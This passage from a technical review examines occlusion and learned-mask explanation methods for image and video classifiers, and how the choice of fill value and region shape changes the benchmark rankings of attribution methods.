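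These masks work like adversarial examples, which are images with a faint pattern computed to fool a network. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, point out that searching for a mask and searching for an adversarial example are nearly the same problem. The size penalty does not prevent such patterns. Suppose that hiding a suitable pixel by 5% lowers the class score by 0.0005. Doing this to 20,000 well-chosen pixels lowers the score by 10, enough to reverse almost any prediction. The total amount hidden is equivalent to only 1,000 pixels, which adds a penalty of 0.1 at λ = 0.0001. Hiding an object to get the same result would add a far larger penalty.

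Fong and Vedaldi found that constant and noise fills invite such patterns more than blur does, because they allow sharp colour contrasts. They therefore used blur and added three restrictions:

- A smoothness penalty, total variation, charges for differences between neighbouring mask values.
- The search sets only 28 by 28 values, and the method enlarges them eightfold and blurs the result, so 784 numbers control 50,176 pixels.
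- Random shifts of up to three pixels make the mask useless if it depends on exact alignment with the image.

A smooth, coarse mask has to treat neighbouring pixels alike, so it cannot pick out the few thousand pixels whose small changes add up. But it also can't follow thin or scattered evidence. Put the ten positions of $\max(x_3, x_8)$ in the middle of a much longer input, charge 0.02 for each hidden position and add a charge for every border between hidden and visible positions. Hiding positions 3 and 8 separately creates four borders, and hiding the block from 3 to 8 creates two:

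| Charge per border | Cost of hiding 3 and 8 separately | Cost of hiding 3 to 8 as a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

With the higher smoothness penalty, the best mask is the same block of six that the sliding window marked, because the penalty makes the search favor a particular shape again.

Raising the resolution doesn't solve this, because a finer mask is harder to optimise. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that earlier methods reach an insertion score of 66% with masks of 7 by 7 values but only 59% with 28 by 28 or 224 by 224. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability recovers as pixels return in order of importance. A better search, iGOS++, raises these figures to 73% and 72%, so the search, not the finer mask, caused much of the loss.

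In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) object that a smooth mask cannot separate a relevant pattern from an irrelevant one in the same place, such as an animal's outline from the texture next to it. Their method, ShearletX, writes the image as a sum of shearlets, which are small elongated waves of many sizes, positions and directions. It then masks the weight of each wave instead of masking pixels. The search keeps few waves and little total brightness, and it has no smoothness penalty.

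Kolek and colleagues define an artifact as an edge in the explanation that the original image lacks, and they prove that masking the shearlets of a continuous image can't create one. The proof covers the finished explanation but not the images the classifier receives during the search, in which random noise replaces the hidden shearlets. ShearletX also favors evidence that few shearlets can represent, such as a clean edge, because it penalizes keeping such evidence less than keeping an irregular texture.

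### What the learned masks found

Some of the masks showed that the network relied on unexpected parts of the picture. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask hid the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network, GoogLeNet, perhaps because the training pictures for this class contained more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper, but covering the bumper raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Covering the area that the learned mask marked lowered it considerably.

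They also checked whether masks learned with blur work with other fills. They simplified the masks for 5,000 images into hidden and visible areas and applied all three fills. Each fill lowered the class probability quickly. This is good evidence that the masks do not depend entirely on blur, though a comparison with randomly placed regions of equal size would have been useful.

In another test, they compared the mask values at the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 images. The masks hid the eyes more than the feet in all 76 animal classes. For tigers, the values at the feet were on average 3.82 times those at the eyes, but for bison the ratio was 1.07. Each measurement covered 5 by 5 pixels, less than one 8-pixel-wide cell of the coarse mask, so the test can distinguish a head from a foot but hardly an eye from a nose.

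Comparisons of learned masks with occlusion gave mixed results. When Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around the highlighted areas, 43% to 44% of the boxes from learned masks failed to match the object, compared with 49% to 51% for a sliding patch. The sliding patch did better in the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point lies on the object. On about 20,000 COCO images, it was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the learned mask. A soft-edged, blurred circle of one fixed size scored 45.4%, and choosing among circles of several sizes gave 42.3%.

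Fong and Vedaldi did not expect the mask to do well at pointing, since a minimal mask may mark an informative detail outside the object. They also found that it failed on very small objects. They attribute this to the penalties on size and roughness, which favour well-formed masks for easily visible objects, so settings that suit a large object can miss a small one in the same image.

### An explicit area

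The weights on the penalties have no natural scale, because they trade a probability against an area and an area against roughness. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. The paper's solution is to fix the visible area as a share a of the image and search only for the best shape:

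$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a} f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big).$$

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks, which the method builds by placing soft discs on a coarse grid and taking the highest value wherever discs overlap. The region can have almost any outline, but no part of it can be thinner than a disc.

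Fong and colleagues computed masks that keep 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the image and blur the rest. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, 5% is the area of a 50-pixel square and 20% is the area of a 100-pixel square. They use the smallest mask that restores the class score of the intact image as the explanation, and call this mask an extremal perturbation. For a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the full photograph.

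Sweeping the area also let them test whether more visible evidence always helps. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal one. Many images pass this test easily, though, because it only compares areas below the extremal one. With the six areas above, there is nothing to compare for an image whose extremal area is 5% or 10%.

Fong and colleagues write that their method removes all tunable settings from the optimisation. This is true of the penalty weights in practice, but the user still chooses the list of areas, the size of the discs, the strength of the blur and the score to restore. The pointing game shows how much the areas matter. A plain mask has no highest point, so they added up masks of four areas and smoothed the sum. The areas ranged from 2.5% to 20% for Pascal VOC but from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, because its objects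 are smaller. Choosing these areas takes the same judgement as choosing a window width, with the advantage that the number is visible and has a clear meaning.

### Random grids

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random cells of a grid instead of searching for a region. It starts with a 7 by 7 grid and keeps each cell with a probability of one half. It then smoothly enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image and crops a 224-pixel square at a random offset. Each cell is then 32 pixels wide but can lie anywhere. Covert and colleagues point out that the enlargement produces values between 0 and 1, so pixels near a cell's edge become darker without disappearing.

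Masking pixels independently may trigger the same adversarial effects as an unrestricted learned mask, so RISE uses a coarse grid. The 7 by 7 grid also reduces the number of possible masks from $2^{50{,}176}$ to $2^{49}$, which is still far more than the 4,000 or 8,000 that RISE samples.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.662 for a 64-pixel sliding window. RISE ran the network 8,000 times, while the window had 441 positions at a stride of 8. The window was twice as wide as a RISE cell, and Petsiuk and colleagues tried no other width. The improvement could therefore come from hiding several regions together, from the smaller cells or from the extra runs.

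The RISE paper argues that its method is less sensitive to object size than a fixed patch, because neighbouring cells can combine into larger regions. But it also reports that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially for objects of different sizes. A cell can't shrink to fit a small object, and hiding a large object requires a single mask to hide many cells.

Searching for the best shape brought only a small gain in the pointing game, where Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations beat their reimplementation of RISE by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points across two networks and two datasets.

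### Following objects through a video

In a video, even a window of the right size soon hides the wrong thing. If a diver falls through the picture, a fixed block covers the diver in one frame and empty sky in the next. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, let the hidden region move with the object:

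1. Place points 8 pixels apart on the first frame, which gives 196 points on a frame of 112 by 112 pixels.
2. Move each point from frame to frame by optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves.
3. Hide a 16 by 16 square around the point in every frame, until the point leaves the picture.
4. Combine each moving square with the three others whose motion is most similar.
5. Run the network on the altered video and record its output.

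The squares stay the same size, but the combined region can roughly follow a person's shape. The formula in step 4 compares only the motion of the points, not the distance between them, so it could also join two people who run side by side. If the camera turns, the background also moves together.

The table compares the method with a fixed block. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

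| Videos and network | Deletion, fixed | Deletion, moving | Insertion, fixed | Insertion, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, R3D | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.585 | 0.646 |
| UCF101, R(2+1)D | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| Kinetics-700, R3D | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.310 | 0.326 |
| Kinetics-700, R(2+1)D | 0.076 | 0.057 | 0.378 | 0.369 |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 0.167 | 0.121 | 0.214 | 0.197 |
| Kinetics-400, TimeSFormer | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.263 | 0.218 |

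The moving region improved deletion in all six cases but insertion in only three. On UCF101, it also pointed to the acting person more often, in 68% of cases instead of 52% with R3D and 75% instead of 60% with R(2+1)D. Some of the improvement may come from hiding the evidence for longer, because the moving region followed its target through all the frames while the fixed block covered only half of them. Combining the squares added little, raising the gap between insertion and deletion from 0.482 to 0.489 for R3D on UCF101.

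### Hiding a concept

Another option is to choose the region by its meaning. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a classifier relies on a named concept, such as a smile. The method uses SigLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, to find the 50 images that best match the concept. It then compares each patch of these images with the text and hides the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The concept's score is the average drop in the class probability, divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

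The threshold works much like an area budget. Because it is relative, it selects about 7% of the patches for both a necklace and a head of hair, even though they differ greatly in size. Tokas and colleagues found that results were stable for thresholds up to about 1.75 standard deviations. Above that, the hidden regions became too small and the results quickly got worse.

They compared the method's ranking of concepts with reference scores, which they computed by blacking out each concept along its outline. For a ResNet-18 trained on celebrity faces, the method's rank correlation was 0.615, compared with 0.319 for TCAV, an older method that looks for concepts in a network's internal features. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, the method's correlation was 0.315 and the best competitor's was 0.168. But the reference scores also come from hiding regions, which favours a method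 that does the same.

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a test that doesn't use such reference scores. They put a block, with a different colour for each class, into a growing share of the training images, so the classifiers came to rely on it instead of the real concepts. The concept scores fell accordingly, with correlations of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. This shows that the scores track how much the classifier uses real concepts overall, but it doesn't show that each region has the right outline.

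The paper also contains a real case of backup evidence. A network that finds crop fields receives two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation" in just one image had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the network has learned how such areas change with the seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image alone gave the network enough evidence. Even if a concept-shaped region fits the evidence within one image, it can miss a second copy elsewhere.

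### What blur leaves and a flat patch adds

Hide and Seek has seven fills to choose from:

| Fill | What remains or appears |
|---|---|
| Blur (σ = 20 pixels) | coarse colour remains, and some colour from outside the region spreads in |
| Black | a flat patch that the classifier may respond to |
| White | a flat patch, but one that changes dark hair, which black would barely alter |
| Mean colour of ImageNet | a flat, brownish-grey patch |
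| Opposite hue | all shapes, textures and brightness remain |
| Noise | visible speckle |
| Blurred noise | a smooth patch without the original content |

The last two fills, noise and blurred noise, are darker than their names suggest. The noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the method clips negative values to 0, so half of the values are black and nearly all the others are dark. Blurring the noise gives an almost uniform patch of brightness about 8. Three of the seven fills are therefore black or close to it.

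For each image and each fill, the method subtracts SigLIP's vector for the masked image from its vector for the original. It then picks the fill whose difference vector is closest in direction to the concept. This is a sensible check that the fill removes the concept and little else, but it ignores the size of the change and tests SigLIP rather than the classifier under study. Because the fill is chosen separately for each image, one smile may be scored against a black fill and another against a blurred one, and the average mixes the two. Tokas and colleagues do not report results for each fill, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice matters.

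Blur has a scale of its own. At the centre of a uniform disc with radius R, a blur with standard deviation σ leaves a share

$$1 - e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

of the disc's contrast with a uniform background. With Fong and Vedaldi's σ of 10 pixels, a disc with a radius of 5 pixels keeps 12% of its contrast and one with a radius of 20 keeps 86%. Blur thus removes a dog's whiskers but hardly changes the colour of a red bus. If the network recognises the bus by its colour, even a perfectly shaped mask won't reveal that. Texture can survive indirectly too: Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier often fills in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

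Filling a region with a flat colour removes its original colours but makes its outline visible as a shape. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. A free shape can make this problem worse than a rectangle would, because a black region that follows a bird's outline is a silhouette of the bird.

### What takes the place of window width

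All of these methods still have to favour some shapes over others, because there are too many possible masks to try them all and an unrestricted search finds adversarial patterns. Learned masks tend to be large and rounded, at a scale that depends on the penalties and the grid. Fong and colleagues make that scale explicit with an area budget. Hide and Seek takes its outlines from SigLIP, and LIME takes them from the colour boundaries of superpixels, so an error in either set of outlines can be mistaken for a property of the classifier.

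A mask of free shape is still useful when evidence is scattered, because it can hide two distant parts and leave the area between them visible. But its settings need the same check as a window width, which is to vary the penalty, area or threshold and see which regions persist.

The hidden region still needs a fill, and the fill can matter as much as the shape. In a faster version of their video method, Uchiyama and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation, which needs only one gradient. They meant to fill each region with random values that suit its surroundings, but averaging a linear model's output over such values gives the same result as using their mean, so the fill amounts to a local average colour. With the same moving regions, using this fill instead of zero raised the pointing score on R3D from 0.547 to 0.763. Replacing the fixed block with a moving region gave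 a smaller gain, from 0.522 to 0.682.

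## How the occlusion value reorders explanation methods in benchmarks

Many of the comparisons so far relied on deletion scores. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the deletion test to colour photographs. Nobody knows which pixels a network really uses, so the test relies on the network's own output when pixels are hidden. The hidden pixels must be filled with something, so a benchmark needs its own occlusion value, and changing that value can change which explanation method ranks first.

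### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion metric averages the classifier's output as features are removed, most important first, so a lower average is better. The insertion metric, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, starts from a fully hidden input and restores features in the same order, so a higher average is better.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that restoring the k most important of d features leaves the d − k least important ones hidden. A complete insertion curve is therefore a deletion curve for the reversed feature order, read backwards.

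For example, the three-weight model from the first section has weights (1, 2, −3) and outputs 1.6 for the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). An occlusion map made with black ranks the features 2, 1, 3, and one made with white ranks them 3, 1, 2. The table shows the model's output during deletion for both maps, first with black as the deletion test's fill and then with white.

| Features hidden | Black test, black map | Black test, white map | White test, black map | White test, white map |
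|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.475 | 1.125 | 1.725 | −0.125 |

Each map scores better on the deletion test when the test uses the same occlusion value, black or white, that produced the map. The insertion test ranks the maps the same way. Starting from black, the black map averages 1.125 and the white map 0.475, because the two orders happen to be exact opposites. Neither metric can help a researcher choose between black and white as an occlusion value, since running the test requires making the same choice.

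### Four ways to perturb a region

Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 most relevant ones, or 15.7% of the image, with random colours. They repeated this ten times per image and averaged the drop in the class score over all steps. They compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets:

- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and keeps its total constant from layer to layer;
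- deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's technique for projecting internal activity back onto the image;
- sensitivity, which scores a pixel by the size of the output's gradient there.

LRP came first on all three datasets. Sensitivity did worse than a random order on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but better than random on MIT Places, at least at the start, although the classifier was the same. Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to the SUN397 photographs lying outside the classifier's training data.

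An appendix to the paper sets out what a good perturbation should do. It should remove information without adding false structure, and it should neither disrupt the statistics of the image much nor move it far from real photographs. Samek and colleagues compared four candidates:

- *Uniform*: every pixel gets a random colour, with all colours equally likely.
- *Dirichlet*: every pixel gets a random colour from a distribution meant to match the colours of real images.
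- *Constant*: every pixel gets the average colour at its position across all images.
- *Blur*: a bell-shaped blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels smooths the region.

To compare fills, one study ranked the regions of SUN397 photographs with LRP and replaced them in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. The classifier's score should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so the study looked for the fill that gave the largest area between the two score curves.

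Blur removed too little, since by the formula in the previous section, a round spot as wide as one region keeps about 68% of its contrast at the centre. The constant colours also lowered the score only gradually. Both kinds of noise produced much larger gaps, but they also made the score fall faster when the least relevant regions were removed first. Removing irrelevant regions should barely lower the score, so the noise itself probably caused some of the drop.

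The criteria conflict for uniform noise, which removes a lot of information but looks nothing like a photograph. Samek and colleagues chose it for their main comparison because they consider a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They also argue that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage, since it does not depend on the principle behind LRP. But they compared fills using only LRP maps. A fill that separates LRP's top regions from its bottom ones may suit LRP better than the other two methods, and repeating the comparison with those methods would have shown whether it does.

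Gevaert and colleagues later considered the mean colour, blur and noise. Their noise ranges from 0 to 1 on standardised pixel values, where 0 is the mean, so it is never darker than average.

### When a random order beats Grad-CAM

The width of the hidden regions also matters in these tests. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked ImageNet photographs one pixel at a time, with zeros in one experiment and noise in another. At first, masking pixels in random order lowered the score of the correct class faster than following the order from Grad-CAM, which marks connected areas. The advantage shrank as they masked more pixels. Taken at face value, this result would rank a random order above Grad-CAM as an explanation of the network.

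Wang and Wang noticed that the best-scoring attribution methods also scatter their top pixels across the image. Zeroing scattered pixels disrupts the whole image, while zeroing a connected patch leaves the rest intact. To separate the effect of scatter from that of relevance, they masked a random selection of the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the classifier's score faster than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's own order or at random from the whole image. The advantage disappeared as the selection approached all N pixels and the gaps between masked pixels closed.

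The result therefore depends on both the position of the pixels and how isolated they are. A method can improve its deletion score by producing a grainier map, without finding better evidence. Averaging each map over larger regions before the test removes much of this advantage, but the tester then has to choose their size.

### Forty occlusion strategies

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, built 40 versions of the test and ran the same attribution methods through all of them on 100 ImageNet photographs. They combined two ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in their training, with four numbers of regions per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and five fills:

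- the mean colour of the dataset;
- the corresponding part of a random training image;
- a single colour drawn from the photograph itself;
- cv2, a classical algorithm that continues the surrounding pixels into the gap;
- a diffusion model that paints plausible content.

On a 224-pixel image, the regions would have about the area of squares 45, 22, 10 and 3 pixels wide.

The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of explanation methods when Blücher and colleagues removed the most influential regions first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. Three well-known methods show how much a method's rank can change. Saliency is the gradient-based method that Samek and colleagues call sensitivity.

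| Rank | Training image, most influential first | Training image, least influential first | Diffusion, most influential first | Diffusion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Changing either the fill value or the order of removal is enough to move integrated gradients between first and last place. A researcher could therefore pick a version of the test that favours almost any method, and most papers report only one version.

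Blücher and colleagues introduced the R-OMS score (for "reference out-of-model-scope") to judge the versions themselves. They hide regions in random order, record the probability of the class that the network gave the intact image, and average it over all the steps. They take a high score as a sign that the network's outputs on the altered images are reliable. They track the original class rather than whichever class has the highest probability, because a network can assign a high probability to "checkerboard" when shown a photograph of a dog covered in squares. The R-OMS score would be low in that case.

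The score also allows a rough comparison of the choices in an occlusion explanation. On average, changing the fill moved the score by 0.188, the number of regions by 0.074, the network by 0.055 and the shape of the regions by 0.037. In these experiments, the fill mattered about two and a half times as much as the size of the regions. The simple fills scored higher with a few large regions, while the two inpainting methods scored higher with many small ones.

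Training made a surprising difference between two networks with the same architecture. The one trained on heavily altered copies of its training images recognised photographs with large flat patches that the other could no longer classify. We therefore can't judge whether a grey square is harmless by looking at it, or even by knowing the type of network.

The simple fills scored higher when the regions followed the outlines of objects, probably because the filled regions left silhouettes. Patches from other photographs scored low because they did not match the rest of the picture, even though each patch was natural on its own.

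Diffusion consistently scored highest. On a vision transformer, its results came close to those of dropping tokens, both in the R-OMS score and in the network's internal features. Blücher and colleagues see this as evidence that diffusion is a natural replacement. The resemblance is interesting, but the high score alone is weak support. A fill that put the original pixels back would score even higher, because the network would lose no information. The R-OMS score can't distinguish a fill that keeps images realistic from one that fails to remove the evidence, as with the regenerated snow around the husky.

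### The symmetric relevance gain

The R-OMS score helps explain why the two orders of removal disagree. Suppose a gentle fill gives a random order an average probability of 0.7. Removing the most influential regions first could lower this to 0 at best, a gain of 0.7, while removing the least influential first could raise it to 1 at best, a gain of only 0.3. With a harsh fill and a random average of 0.1, the largest possible gains are 0.1 and 0.9. A harsh fill therefore leaves little room to separate good methods from bad ones when the most influential regions are removed first, as does a gentle fill when the least influential are removed first.

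The experiments support this. The spread between methods correlated with the R-OMS score at 0.88 when the most influential regions were occluded first and at −0.92 when the least influential regions were occluded first.

Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two tests. Let MIF be the average output when the most influential regions go first and LIF the average when the least influential do. The symmetric relevance gain is

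$$\text{SRG} = (\text{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}) + (\text{R-OMS} - \text{MIF}) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}.$$

The random average cancels, so a random order scores 0 on average under every fill. A perfect order could in principle score 1. Across the 40 versions of the test, the number of different rankings fell to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate gains.

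The cancellation helps, but it removes only an offset that all methods share. In the example with three weights, when the test fills with black, the black map has an SRG of 1.125 − 0.475 = 0.65 and the white map has −0.65. When the test fills with white, the black map has −1.85 and the white map has 1.85. The order reverses because the fill changes which features count as important.

Samek and colleagues had already used the area between the two curves for the opposite purpose, choosing the fill that gave the largest area. This makes sense only if the area depends on the fill. Both uses can be reasonable, since a fill may increase every method's area without changing how the methods rank. Experiments are needed to show whether the ranking stays the same, and the result may depend on which methods and fills are compared.

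Blücher and colleagues also used SRG to compare more methods, including some that work by hiding regions. The next table shows the results beside those of a separate test, which used the diffusion fill and hid regions only in order from most to least influential. Both tests used 25 regions, and higher scores are better. Prediction difference hides one region at a time, like ordinary occlusion, while ArchAttribute reveals one region of a completely hidden image.

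| Method | SRG, test fills with cv2 | Gain over random, test fills with diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, cv2 fill | 0.47 | – |
| Shapley values, training-image fill | – | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean fill | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Prediction difference | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Input × gradient | 0.05 | 0.02 |

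The two columns broadly agree, but some methods change order. LRP is behind Shapley values with a mean fill in one column and slightly ahead in the other. Prediction difference and ArchAttribute also swap places; both used the cv2 fill in the first column and training images in the second. Integrated gradients used a zero baseline throughout, so its low scores apply to that baseline and may not apply to the method in general.

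Methods that hide regions also score higher when they use the same fill as the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set of values with all four. The matching fill came first in three of the SRG tests and a very close second in the other, and the worst mismatch lowered the score by 0.072. That drop is large compared with the 0.02 gap between LRP and prediction difference but small compared with the gap between Shapley values and input × gradient, so the benchmark measures more than whether the fills match.

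### Eleven baselines

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested a wider range of fills. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and ran similar tests on a vision transformer. Their eleven fills were:

- five flat colours: zero, a random colour, the mean and the median of the dataset, and the mean of the image itself;
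- two kinds of noise, uniform and normal;
- two ways of shuffling pixels, across the whole image or within a small area;
- two ways of scrambling the waves that make up the image in a Fourier transform, by mixing up either their strengths or their positions.

The deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill value on both networks. The insertion ranking looked much steadier on the ResNet and somewhat less steady on the transformer, so insertion could seem the safer choice.

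Picard and colleagues argue against that conclusion. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing its internal features in the network with those of the most similar training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the fill. They suggest that insertion favours whichever method makes the image recognisable in the fewest steps, and that this produces similar rankings for different fills.

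Part of the contrast follows from the shape of the curves and would appear even with a perfect explanation. Suppose that, with a good map, the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the first fifth of the pixels is restored, then stays at 1. Then 44% of the area under the insertion curve comes from images with at least half of their pixels hidden. The corresponding deletion curve falls to 0 by the time a fifth of the pixels has been removed, so its entire area comes from images with at least 80% of their pixels visible.

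Deletion ranks methods by how quickly the classifier's output drops as pixels are replaced. The fill value can speed up that drop while most of the picture is still visible, so the problem remains even if deletion scores mostly familiar images.

The fills also showed a trade-off between removing information and keeping images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how much information each fill removed by how far it lowered the network's class scores, and the fills that removed more moved the images further from the training data. However, the scores may fall simply because an image is unlike the training data, and the measure can count that drop as removed information. The trade-off is plausible, but the two quantities are not independent enough to show how strong it is.

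Picard and colleagues also tested some fills by covering the whole image with them. The ResNet confidently assigned a class to most of these images, so those fills were far from neutral.

They disagree with Blücher and colleagues about generated content. In another example besides the husky, one attribution method selects scattered pixels and another selects a structured area. A diffusion model fills both gaps with much the same content, so the two maps receive the same deletion score. Blücher and colleagues would count the realistic images as a strength of the fill. The objection to the fill seems stronger for a test of explanations, because a fill that repairs every kind of damage can't show which map found the evidence.

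Picard and colleagues also repeated the SRG test with ten fills and twelve attribution methods. The rankings again changed with the fill, and they judge SRG to be as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the earlier, more favourable result to a lack of fills that remove much information. They may be right, though Blücher and colleagues did include patches from other photographs, which severely disrupted the networks. The larger number of methods could also matter. Seven entries, including a random order, can be ranked in 5,040 ways and twelve in about 479 million, so small changes in score will produce more rankings in the larger test.

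### The best order for a weighted sum

Picard and colleagues show that the fill can change the winner even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Let $u_1, \dots, u_d$ be the order in which the test hides the d features, and let $x^{(k)}$ be the input with the first k of them set to zero. Feature $u_i$ is still visible in the first i − 1 of these inputs, so the outputs add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (i-1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}.$$

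The multiplier is 0 for the first feature and d − 1 for the last. The sum is therefore smallest when the feature with the largest $w_i x_i$ goes first and the others follow in descending order. For a linear model, that is the order given by occlusion with zero, RISE, integrated gradients from zero and input × gradient, so all four get the best possible deletion score. (The printed proof has the multipliers the wrong way round, but its conclusion is correct.)

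Their second case adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each hidden feature instead of setting it to zero. The number is ½ on average, and feature $u_i$ carries it in d − i + 1 of the altered inputs. The expected sum is

$$d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}.$$

The original values appear only in the first term, which is the same for every order, so the best order depends on the weights alone. Picard and colleagues conclude that the largest weight should go first. This would make saliency the best method, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights.

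The sign is wrong. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the sum is smallest when the feature with the lowest weight comes first. With weights (1, 2, −3), the paper's recommended order is 2, 1, 3, which gives expected outputs of 1.6, 2.6, 3.1 and 1.6, with an average of 2.225. The reverse order gives 1.6, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.6, with an average of 0.975. Under this noise, descending order of weight is the worst possible order. It would be the best if the noise were negative on average, and all orders would tie if the noise averaged zero.

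Their broader claim still holds after the correction, since the best order follows $w_i x_i$ in one test and the weights in the other. But the second test adds noise to the pixels, whereas their experiments replaced the pixels with noise. Replacing a feature with a random number between 0 and 1 lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$ on average, the same amount as replacing it with mid-grey.

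More generally, for a linear model, ranking inputs by $w_i(x_i - r)$ scores best on a deletion test with the constant r. These values are the occlusion scores for the same r, so an occlusion map always scores best on the test that uses its own occlusion value, as the black and white maps did above. Pham and colleagues found much the same with text.

Wang and Wang also discuss the linear case but draw a different conclusion. A weight measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while $w_i x_i$ measures how much the feature contributes compared with zero. They argue that a test of contributions should not rank a method that measures sensitivity. This is a sound reason to leave saliency out of some comparisons, but it doesn't settle the choice between black and white, because both maps measure contributions and differ only in the reference.

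### An image with zero activations

Picard and colleagues propose to derive the fill from the network under test. The last layer of a typical classifier takes a list of activations h from the layer before it and computes the class scores as $Wh + b$. Their baseline is an image for which h is as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\|h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

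Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image from waves with strengths r and phases φ. The strengths stay fixed at their average over the dataset, which gives the image a natural mixture of coarse and fine detail, and the search adjusts only the phases. The result depends on the network but not on the photograph, so it can't restore the snow behind a husky as an infilled patch can. The search produced very different images for nine networks, which supports the view that no single image is empty for every network.

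In the comparison, the new baseline removed more information than the existing fills while staying closer to the training data. The design makes this result likely, because the search lowers the activations that determine the class scores, and removal is measured from those scores. If the activation vector h reaches zero, its distance to the most similar training image is the smallest norm of any activation vector in the training set. A better trade-off between these two measures doesn't show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct.

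Zero activations can still favor one class. With h = 0, the class scores equal the biases b, which can differ between classes. If the biases for "cat" and "dog" are 0 and 2, the "empty" image gets a probability of 0.88 for "dog". That would violate Picard and colleagues' requirement that the scores for a blank image be almost equal. The biases may be similar in a network trained on balanced classes, but the search does not ensure this.

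The position of zero is also a convention. Suppose a class score is 2h + 1, where h is a single activation. A network that uses h′ = h − 3 instead, with a score of 2h′ + 7, gives the same output for every image. But the search would look for an image with h = 0 and a score of 1 in the first network, and for one with h′ = 0, and so h = 3 and a score of 7, in the second. This definition of missing information therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on what it outputs. Many networks have a natural zero because their activations can't be negative, but an image that activates no features is still a particular kind of image.

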